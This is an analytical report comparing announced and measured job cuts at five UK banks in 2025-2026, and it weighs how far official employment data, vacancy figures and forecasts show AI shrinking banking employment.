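Barclays plans to cut a larger share of its staff per year than any of the other four banks has cut or announced. But its plan covers one year, while most of the other figures cover different periods or count jobs differently. HSBC may be cutting UK staff faster than Barclays.

### The five banks in one table

Each percentage below is the number of jobs divided by the bank's staff at the start of the period. The yearly rate is that percentage divided by the number of years in the period.

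| Bank | Jobs | Period | Starting staff | Share | Per year | Gross or net | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 5,000 | 2026 | about 93,000 | 5.4% | 5.4% | Unclear, probably gross | Company plan, partly carried out |
| NatWest | 1,400 | January to September 2026 | 58,720 | 2.4% | 3.2% | Net, leaving out Evelyn Partners | Measured fall |
| Standard Chartered | at least 7,650 | May 2026 to 2030 | about 82,000 | 9.3% | 2.0% | Net within support functions | Company target of 15%, converted using a press count of support staff |
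| HSBC | 5,143 | January 2025 to June 2026 | 211,304 | 2.4% | 1.6% | Net | Measured fall |
| HSBC | 20,000 | Three to five years | 208,720 | 9.6% | 1.9% to 3.2% | Unclear | Press report, unconfirmed |
| Lloyds | | 2027 to 2030 | about 60,000 | | | | Company savings plan with no job number |

The Barclays percentage uses the end-of-2025 staff total from *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026). The period is a full year, so the percentage is also the yearly rate.

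NatWest's headcount fell by 1,400, or 2.4%, in nine months, which is 3.2% a year (2.4% × 12/9). HSBC's also fell by 2.4%, but over 18 months, which is 1.6% a year, half of NatWest's rate.

Standard Chartered gave no starting date for its target. If the period runs from May 2026 to the end of 2030, about 4.6 years, the cut is 2.0% a year. Counting from June 2025, the date of the press figure for support staff, would lower that to 1.7%.

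Lloyds' row has no job number, and the table leaves out the bank's 2025 redundancy warning to about 6,000 technology staff.

### Which comparisons are fair?

NatWest and HSBC are the soundest pair to compare because both figures are measured net falls in full-time-equivalent staff. However, NatWest's yearly rate depends on the last quarter of 2026 resembling the first three. Its fall for the year will be 2.4% if no more jobs go and 4.1% if another 1,000 go.

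Comparing Barclays with NatWest is riskier, because Barclays' figure is a plan and probably doesn't subtract new hires. If Barclays hired about 2,000 people during 2026, its net fall would be about 3,000 jobs, or 3.2%, the same rate as NatWest's.

The first half of 2026 allows a comparison over the same six months, using only jobs that had already gone:

| Bank | Jobs gone, January to June 2026 | Share of staff at the end of 2025 |
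|---|---|---|
| HSBC | 2,559 | 1.2% |
| Barclays | about 1,000 | 1.1% |
| NatWest | about 400 | 0.7% |

Barclays was therefore not ahead by the summer, and its high rate for the year depends on the 4,000 jobs due to go in the second half. NatWest also sped up, losing 1,000 jobs in the third quarter. That is an annual rate of 6.9%, or just over 5% without the staff of Mentor, the consultancy it sold. One quarter is a short period to judge by, but NatWest's recent pace may be close to Barclays' for the whole year.

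The comparison between Barclays and Standard Chartered is the least reliable, because a yearly rate makes a short round of cuts look faster than a long programme. If Barclays cut nothing more before the end of 2030, its 5,000 job cuts would average 1,000 a year over five years, or 1.1% of its staff a year, about half of Standard Chartered's rate.

Barclays may well cut more, since it made a cut of the same size in 2023. HRreview's *Barclays slashes 5,000 jobs* put that round at about 6% of a workforce of 84,000, so the 2026 round is slightly smaller relative to the bank. If the 84,000 and 93,000 staff were counted in the same way, Barclays had about 9,000 more employees at the end of 2025 than around the time of the earlier cut, so a large gross cut need not leave a bank smaller a few years later. Some of the additional employees came with Tesco Bank.

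Standard Chartered's target covers only support functions, so it makes sense to compare those separately. Its 15% cut over 4.6 years is 3.3% a year. Human Resources Director's *Barclays cuts 5,000 jobs as it leans on AI to lower costs* (2026) applies Barclays' 60% figure for support functions to the second-half cuts, which would mean about 2,400 of the 4,000 jobs. (As EconoTimes pointed out, the 60% may not be a share of jobs.) Barclays would need more than 73,000 support staff, nearly four-fifths of its workforce, for 2,400 to be less than 3.3% of them. The share at Standard Chartered is 62%. So Barclays is probably cutting support jobs faster this year, even though its support staff total is unknown.

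The yearly rates also give some idea of whether a bank needs redundancies. Richard Foster-Fletcher, a researcher quoted by CFOtech UK, said of a sector-wide forecast that 10% over five years "just sounds like standard attrition". By that measure, Standard Chartered could reach its overall number largely through attrition, and so could HSBC on the slower version of its reported plan. Attrition is less likely to be enough at Barclays, where losing 4,000 people in six months is equivalent to 8.7% a year.

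### Without business sales, and for the UK alone

Where possible, the next table leaves out staff who moved to a new employer when their bank sold a business. It also shows the fall in UK staff separately. The UK column covers 2025 because that is the latest full year for which two of the banks have figures.

| Bank | Yearly rate as reported | Yearly rate without business sales | Fall in UK staff, 2025 |
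|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 5.4% | 5.4% | – |
| NatWest | 3.2% | about 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Standard Chartered | 2.0% | 2.0% | – |
| HSBC (measured fall) | 1.6% | below 1.6% | about 5% |

Excluding staff who left through business sales does not change the worldwide order. Barclays attributed its 5,000 to cost actions, not business sales, so its rate stays the same. NatWest's rate falls without Mentor's staff. HSBC has not said how many people left with the businesses it sold, but its rate is already the lowest, and excluding them could only lower it. If 1,000 of its 5,143 had moved to buyers, the rate would be 1.3% a year.

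The order changes much more when only UK staff are counted. HSBC has the lowest worldwide rate of the four banks with figures, but its UK staff fell by about 5% in 2025, if Hong Kong press reports of a 10% fall over 18 months are right. That is more than twice the rate at NatWest, which lost 709 of its roughly 38,300 UK staff that year, or 1.9%.

The gap may have narrowed in 2026. HSBC's UK staff fell by 6.7% in the year to June. NatWest has not published a UK figure for the first nine months of 2026. If all 1,400 jobs it lost were in the UK, its UK staff shrank at an annual rate of 5%. To match HSBC's rate, NatWest would need to have lost about 1,900 UK jobs and added about 500 abroad, which is possible because it hired heavily in India in 2025.

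Barclays could come anywhere in a ranking of banks by UK job cuts. Its cuts focus on the UK retail bank, but a significant share will fall in India, where staff do some of the retail bank's back-office work, according to a BBC report cited by Human Resources Director. Losing a job in Chennai or Pune can therefore count as a cut to the UK business without reducing UK employment. In 2023, roughly a quarter of Barclays' cuts were in Britain, according to HRreview.

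This comparison assumes that half of Barclays' 93,000 staff work in the UK. If a quarter of the 5,000 cuts again fell there, Barclays' UK workforce would shrink by 2.7%. To match HSBC's 6.7%, about 3,100 of the cuts would have to be in the UK. Barclays could therefore be cutting a much smaller share of its UK staff than HSBC, or roughly the same share, depending on where the jobs go.

### The order of announcements

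| Date | Bank | What became public | Source of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Lloyds | About 6,000 technology and engineering staff told their jobs might be at risk | Press |
| Autumn 2025 | NatWest | About 600 roles cut | Press coverage of its results |
| March 2026 | HSBC | Possible cuts affecting about 20,000 roles | Press, unconfirmed |
| 19 May 2026 | Standard Chartered | More than 15% of support roles to go by 2030 | Company |
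| July 2026 | Barclays | Up to £500 million for cost actions, with no job number | Company |
| 30 July 2026 | Lloyds | £2 billion of savings by 2030, with no job number | Company |
| Early October 2026 | HSBC | Deep cuts in UK wealth management | Press, unconfirmed |
| 22 October 2026 | Barclays | About 5,000 jobs to go in 2026 | Company |
| 30 October 2026 | NatWest | 1,000 jobs gone in three months | Company |
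| Mid-November 2026 | Barclays | About 200 more jobs to go in the investment bank | Press, unconfirmed |

Standard Chartered was the first of the five to publish a large job target linked to AI. City AM said it had "fired the starting gun in London", while noting the earlier warning at Lloyds. HSBC's possible cuts became public two months before Standard Chartered's target, but only through unnamed sources.

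Barclays announced its cuts eight days before NatWest, mainly because it reported its results earlier. Ingham notes that Barclays was the first of Britain's biggest banks to report that season. But NatWest had already cut its 1,000 jobs by the end of September, three weeks before Barclays gave its number. HSBC's headcount had been falling since early 2025 without any single announcement of that size.

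### DBS and Citigroup

Banks outside Britain had already set large targets. DBS, Singapore's biggest bank, said in 2025 that it would cut its workforce by 10% over three years because of AI, according to 凤凰网's *AI抢饭碗* (2026), which calls it the first large Asian bank to make large-scale cuts for that reason. DBS's target averages 3.3% a year, close to NatWest's rate and well below Barclays'. It came at least several months before Standard Chartered's, and more than a year before if it dates from early 2025.

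Citigroup, a US bank, is cutting 20,000 roles by the end of 2026, four times as many as Barclays. It announced the plan in January 2024 as part of a reorganisation to simplify its management. 凤凰网 lists these cuts among those adding to fears about AI, but does not report that Citigroup attributed them to AI. The article adds that Bank of America and Wells Fargo have also forecast lower staff totals for this year.

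Standard Chartered was the first of the five British banks to publish a job target tied to AI. But Citigroup started a large round of cuts before the recent British announcements, and DBS was early in giving AI as the reason for cuts.

### How specifically the banks attribute cuts to AI

None of the five British banks has said how many of its job cuts are due to AI. Standard Chartered comes closest, but its 15% target also depends on other automation and simpler operations. DBS reportedly attributes its entire 10% cut to AI.

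Barclays has linked AI to lower headcount only among software developers. Reuters, in Business Standard, called its comments "one of the clearest signs yet from a big bank" of AI reducing headcount in such roles. That fairly describes the remark about developers, but Venkatakrishnan also said not all the cuts were due to AI, according to the BBC report cited by Human Resources Director.

Barclays gave similar reasons for its 2023 cuts, but AI was not among them. Most of those cuts were also in support functions, and the bank attributed them to fewer layers of management and better technology and automation, according to Banking Dive. Will Howlett, an analyst at the investment manager Quilter Cheviot, saw the 2026 cuts as a result of years of heavy technology spending. Russ Mould of the investment platform AJ Bell doubted that banks had yet moved far towards widespread use of AI. Both views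 fit a gradual change better than a sudden replacement of staff by AI.

Share Talk reports that NatWest uses AI to automate administrative work and detect fraud, but Thwaite has not linked specific job losses to specific tools. Lloyds and HSBC have not publicly attributed a specific number of job cuts to AI.

Banks therefore tend to link job cuts to AI most clearly when the cuts are still mostly in the future. Standard Chartered has until 2030 to meet its target, while the measured falls at HSBC and NatWest have the weakest stated connection to AI. A bank can more easily say that AI will let it employ fewer people than identify afterwards which jobs were cut because of AI.

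## Is employment shrinking across UK banking?

Employment in UK finance as a whole probably fell in the year to September 2025 and changed little over the next six months. The official figures combine banks with insurers and fund managers, so they can't show whether banking alone is shrinking. They also give little sign that generative AI started a new trend. Finance vacancies were already falling before ChatGPT's release, and over the few years after it they fell about as steeply as vacancies in the rest of the economy.

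### Jobs in finance and insurance

The UK had 1,110,000 jobs in financial and insurance activities in September 2025, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). That was 41,000 (3.6%) fewer than a year earlier, the largest percentage fall of any industry. Jobs across the whole economy fell by 0.3%. The finance total was 1,112,000 in March 2026, according to ONS's June bulletin, and the steepest annual falls were then in information and communication and in manufacturing.

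The fall of 41,000 is uncertain because the estimates come from a sample of businesses, and the ONS gives a margin of 37,000 either way for the finance total. In June the ONS also advised caution about short-term changes in its jobs figures because seasonal patterns seemed to be shifting, and it planned to revise the whole series in September.

The big banks can account for only a small part of the fall of 41,000. HSBC and NatWest together lost about 2,400 UK jobs in 2025, or 6% of that total, if the Hong Kong press figure for HSBC is right. Most of the rest must have come from other firms or from sampling error.

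Over a longer period, employment in the sector has been close to flat. *The UK Financial Services Sector Has Lost Its Edge* (2026), by the consultancy BCG, puts UK finance jobs 1% below their 2011 level, while comparable employment grew 17% in the US and 16% in France. Insurance Post's *Insurance job numbers bounce back after Covid* uses tax authority payroll data, which start later, and finds a 5% rise over about a decade, with a sharp dip during the pandemic.

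| Source | Period | Change in UK finance jobs |
|---|---|---|
| BCG | Since 2011 | −1% |
| Insurance Post | 2014 to 2025 | +5% |
| ONS | September 2024 to September 2025 | −3.6% |
| ONS | September 2025 to March 2026 | +0.2% |

If BCG and ONS count jobs in a similar way, the sector still had slightly more jobs in September 2024 than in 2011, but lost that gain over the following year. The timing would fit an effect from AI, since ChatGPT had been out for nearly two years by September 2024. But one year's fall is weak evidence of a new trend, especially since the fall didn't continue in the next two quarters.

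### What the finance category includes

The category covers banks, insurers, pension funds, fund managers and supporting businesses such as brokers. Jobs are classified by the employer's business, so a software developer's job on a bank's payroll counts as finance, but the same job at an outside technology company does not. Replacing employees with outside contractors can therefore lower the finance total as well as a bank's own staff count.

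*Key facts about UK-based financial and related professional services 2026* (2026), from the industry body TheCityUK, puts banking employment at 388,000 in 2024, a little over a third of the 1.1 million people in financial services. According to the report, the survey behind these numbers is not designed for comparing one year with another, so the banking figure can't be used to measure a decline.

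Even large cuts at banks could therefore be hard to see in the official data. If every bank in Britain cut 5% of its UK staff, about 19,400 jobs would go. That is 1.7% of the finance total and about half of ONS's margin of error. Barclays' 5,000 cuts would be less than 0.5% of the total, even if they were all in the UK.

Estimates of the sector's size also vary between surveys. The *Sector Skills Needs Assessment* (2026) from Skills England, the government's skills agency, says financial services employed 1,364,000 people in 2025. That figure comes from a survey of households, whereas ONS's jobs count relies mainly on data from employers. The two differ by about 250,000, six times the fall that ONS measured.

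Norman reads the banks' third-quarter results as a sign that AI has begun to reduce employment in the sector. This interpretation may be right, but it is based on announcements from a few large companies. The March jobs count was too early to include the cuts that Barclays and NatWest made in the second half of 2026.

### Vacancies since 2022

Vacancies respond faster than total employment because employers can stop advertising jobs long before their workforces shrink much. TheCityUK's *Another look at financial and related professional services labour demand* (2025) uses ONS data to show that finance vacancies fell from a peak of 56,000 in April to June 2022 to an average of about 33,000 in the first three quarters of 2025, a drop of 41%.

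The decline began before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Vacancies across the whole economy also peaked in the first half of 2022, at about 1.3 million, and had fallen by about 44%, to 726,000, by the winter of 2025–26. Finance therefore did no worse than other industries, many of which use AI much less. The end of the post-pandemic hiring boom is a simpler explanation for most of the drop.

AI may still have stopped vacancies from recovering. They were broadly flat in 2025 from a year earlier, but hiring was weak almost everywhere. The House of Commons Library puts total UK vacancies at 690,000 in August to October 2026, and employers had 90,000 fewer people on payroll in July to September than a year before.

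These figures don't show banks separately either. In reply to a freedom of information request about insurance, ONS said it doesn't hold vacancy data for any part of finance and insurance separately, because of how it samples employers.

### Santander UK, Nationwide and TSB

Takeovers make it harder to tell whether employment is shrinking at the next group of UK banks. Nationwide, a customer-owned building society, bought Virgin Money in October 2024. Santander agreed in July 2025 to buy TSB from Sabadell, another Spanish bank.

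A takeover immediately increases the buyer's headcount without creating jobs, and the total then usually falls as the buyer cuts duplicate posts. If a bank with 20,000 staff buys one with 5,000 and later cuts the combined total to 22,500, its workforce is 12.5% larger than before the deal, but 10% of the jobs at the two banks have gone. If 2,000 of the 2,500 lost jobs were duplicates, such as those in a second finance department, AI can explain at most 500 of the losses.

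When Santander announced the TSB deal, it said it expected to save at least £400 million a year, about 13% of the two banks' combined UK costs. If half of that came from job cuts, and each cut saved the £66,000 to £100,000 a year that HSBC's figures imply, 2,000 to 3,000 jobs would go. TSB had only about 5,000 staff, though some of the cuts would be at Santander itself. Santander could make these cuts without AI, because the savings come from running one bank instead of two.

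Santander UK was also cutting jobs before the deal. In March 2025 it announced that it would close 95 branches, putting about 750 jobs at risk, and gave the common reason that customers had moved online.

Nationwide, by contrast, said it did not intend to make material changes to Virgin Money's workforce in the near term. It has no outside shareholders pressing it for higher payouts, so it can probably move more slowly. But it will eventually have to deal with the same duplicate departments, and any cuts that follow could easily be mistaken for cuts caused by AI.

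### Are firms more exposed to AI cutting more jobs?

Comparing firms might separate the effect of AI from that of a weak economy, which sector totals can't do. *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025), by Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London, uses job adverts and online career profiles from 2021 to 2025. It measures how much of each UK firm's work AI could plausibly do, then compares the more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT appeared.

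Employment at highly exposed firms fell by about 4.5% relative to other firms, and junior employment fell by about 5.8%. The larger effect on junior staff makes sense because a firm that needs less routine work can hire fewer beginners.

Because the effect is relative, it can't be turned into a number of lost bank jobs. If less exposed firms grew by 5% over the period, highly exposed firms could have stayed almost the same size and still produced a gap of this kind. The study also measures what AI could do, so a highly exposed bank may have hardly started using it.

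Offshoring is a bigger problem for anyone applying the result to banks. The work that AI can do and the work that a bank can move abroad are both mostly done on a computer. A bank that moved coding from Manchester to Bengaluru would lose UK developers whether or not it used AI, and in British data those losses would look the same as losses caused by AI. HSBC and NatWest have been adding staff in India while their UK workforces shrink.

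Any drop in junior hiring would matter more in finance than in most industries. Skills England finds that 28.3% of the sector's workers are aged 25 to 34, compared with 22.9% of all UK workers. Each bank's graduate hiring figures would be a better test for such a drop than its total staff numbers, which change slowly when most employees stay.

Another approach is to count the reasons employers give for job cuts. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) cites the US firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which found that employers had mentioned AI in 21% of job-cut announcements as of September, more often than any other reason this year. The count covers all industries and, like the British banks' own statements, doesn't measure AI's effect on employment.

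### The Morgan Stanley forecast

The best-known forecast for bank jobs is Morgan Stanley's estimate that European banks could cut more than 200,000 jobs by 2030, which the Financial Times reported at the turn of 2026. Its analysts looked at 35 banks with about 2.1 million employees and assumed that roughly 10% of the jobs would go, mainly in back offices, risk and compliance, as banks adopted AI and closed more branches. Some banks had told the analysts to expect efficiency gains of up to 30%.

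The forecast depends mostly on how much of each productivity gain banks turn into job cuts. If AI made half of a bank's staff 30% more productive, the bank could do the same work with about 11.5% fewer people. The 200,000 figure also includes the effect of branch closures, so it is not purely an estimate of AI's effect.

By June 2026 Morgan Stanley had doubled its forecast of job losses from AI, according to City AM, which put the possible cut at up to 20% of the sector. That would be about 420,000 jobs at the same 35 banks. According to the same article, a senior banker told journalists at a lunch in May that no cull was coming and that AI had had no material effect. The banker had an obvious reason to play down job losses, but Morgan Stanley's forecast is not very firm either, since it doubled within months.

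Spread over five years, the original 10% is 2% a year. Standard Chartered plans the same rate, and NatWest's recent pace is higher, at about 3%, so banks could reach 10% without speeding up much. The newer figure of 20% would require about 4% a year, which is more than NatWest has managed, and most other banks would have to match that rate.

If UK banking lost the same share of jobs as the newer forecast predicts, it would lose about 78,000 of its 388,000 jobs, or 15,500 a year. That annual loss is 1.4% of all finance jobs, so it could take two or three years to show up clearly in the ONS count.

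### A forecast of growth

Skills England projects that employment in ten occupations that matter most to the finance sector, including software developers, financial managers and brokers, will grow by 130,000, or 22.5%, between 2025 and 2035. Another 185,000 workers will be needed to replace people who leave.

This doesn't directly contradict Morgan Stanley, because the ten occupations leave out much of the back office. Two of them are expected to shrink: pensions and insurance clerks, and financial and accounting technicians. A bank could lose clerks while the wider sector gains analysts.

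The two forecasts are harder to reconcile for developers, who account for 61,600 of the extra 130,000 jobs, nearly half, and are the one group in which Barclays says AI is letting it employ fewer people. Skills England projected technology jobs by extending their growth rate from 2021 to 2024, a period that includes the hiring boom. It made no adjustment for AI because it judged that the evidence was not yet strong, though it acknowledges a heightened risk that its figures for these jobs are too high.

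If the number of developers stayed level, the ten occupations would grow by about 12% instead of 22.5%. In Skills England's lower scenario, they still grow by 9%, or 52,300 jobs. But neither scenario allows for a large effect from AI, so they are weak evidence that AI won't have one.

### The jobs finance firms are adding

Hiring figures for 2025 and 2026 suggest that finance firms are changing the mix of their staff as well as cutting jobs. Reuters' *Demand for AI, tech experts pushes UK financial sector vacancies up 12%* (2026) reports that vacancies rose by 12% in 2025, according to a survey by the recruiter Morgan McKinley. Firms particularly wanted skills in AI, regulation and data reporting. Software and computer services made up more than 16% of vacancies, a larger share than investment management or banking.

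Online job adverts have also risen, including for less technical work. TheCityUK counted 31,884 adverts in the third quarter of 2025 for five finance occupations, including analysts, brokers, underwriters and bank clerks. That was about 25% more than a year earlier, but 41% below the peak in early 2022.

Recruiters expected the recovery to continue this year, mostly in London. Vacancysoft (2026), a company that tracks job adverts, forecast about 84,700 professional vacancies in UK financial services in 2026, up 6.2%. It expected vacancies in London to rise by 11.2% to about 46,600. That leaves about 38,100 elsewhere, less than 1% more than in 2025, so a back-office worker in Glasgow or Leeds would gain little from the recovery.

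These figures are more positive than the ONS's flat 33,000, partly because the ONS estimates how many vacancies are open at one time in all kinds of work, while Vacancysoft adds up a year's professional vacancies. Recruitment firms also have a commercial interest in a busy market. Vacancies can also rise while employment falls, for example if a bank dismisses ten clerks and advertises for three AI engineers.

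Lloyds and HSBC are adding AI posts, reportedly more than 1,000 at Lloyds and over 100 at HSBC, which fits that pattern. Neither bank has said how many will go to people whose old jobs have disappeared.

### Proposals from unions, regulators and ministers

Unions mostly want a say before banks introduce AI, and retraining for the staff it affects. Unite attacked Barclays directly, while Aegis the Union, a smaller finance union, takes a milder approach in its campaign *AI Starts with Workers*. Aegis says it does not oppose innovation and accepts that AI can remove repetitive tasks and improve customer service. It surveyed its members in July and August 2026 and is spending the rest of the year asking employers to involve it in decisions about the technology. It is also campaigning for legislation.

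A new law could fill a gap in the present rules on consulting staff. The duty to consult starts only when an employer proposes large numbers of redundancies, and by then a bank may have bought the software and redesigned the work around it. A bank that shrinks by not replacing staff who leave may not have to consult at all. Since April 2026 a tribunal has been able to award staff up to 180 days' pay if their employer fails to consult properly, double the previous maximum. The higher maximum gives employers a stronger reason to follow the rules but doesn't require them to consult any earlier.

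Banks test many AI tools that never affect a job, so an early duty to hold formal talks about each one would slow them down for little benefit. A narrower duty could apply only when a bank expected a tool to reduce staff, though banks could avoid it by being vague about what they expected.

Financial regulators have said less about jobs, which are largely outside their remit. The Financial Conduct Authority is supervising tests of banks' AI, but its task is to protect customers and markets. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, criticised the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. The committee, too, was mainly concerned with harm to consumers and the risk of a financial crisis. The Hong Kong regulator reportedly asked Standard Chartered whether AI was a cover for layoffs, which goes further than anything the British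 authorities have asked in public.

Ministers have concentrated on training. In January 2026 the government expanded a programme that aims to teach AI skills to 10 million workers across all industries by 2030. Basic training should help people who keep their jobs but must use new tools. It is less likely to help a payments clerk become a data engineer, and Skills England says that 99% of the projected growth in its ten finance occupations will need qualifications above school level. The agency plans more work over the next year on how far AI could reduce demand for these jobs.

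Banks have answered in general terms. Barclays told Cameron that it was "building the workforce and skills needed" for its strategy and its customers. NatWest is putting all its staff through a course on AI ethics, and Standard Chartered has promised to help people retrain for jobs inside or outside the bank. None of the three has publicly guaranteed retraining or another post to everyone whose job it cuts.
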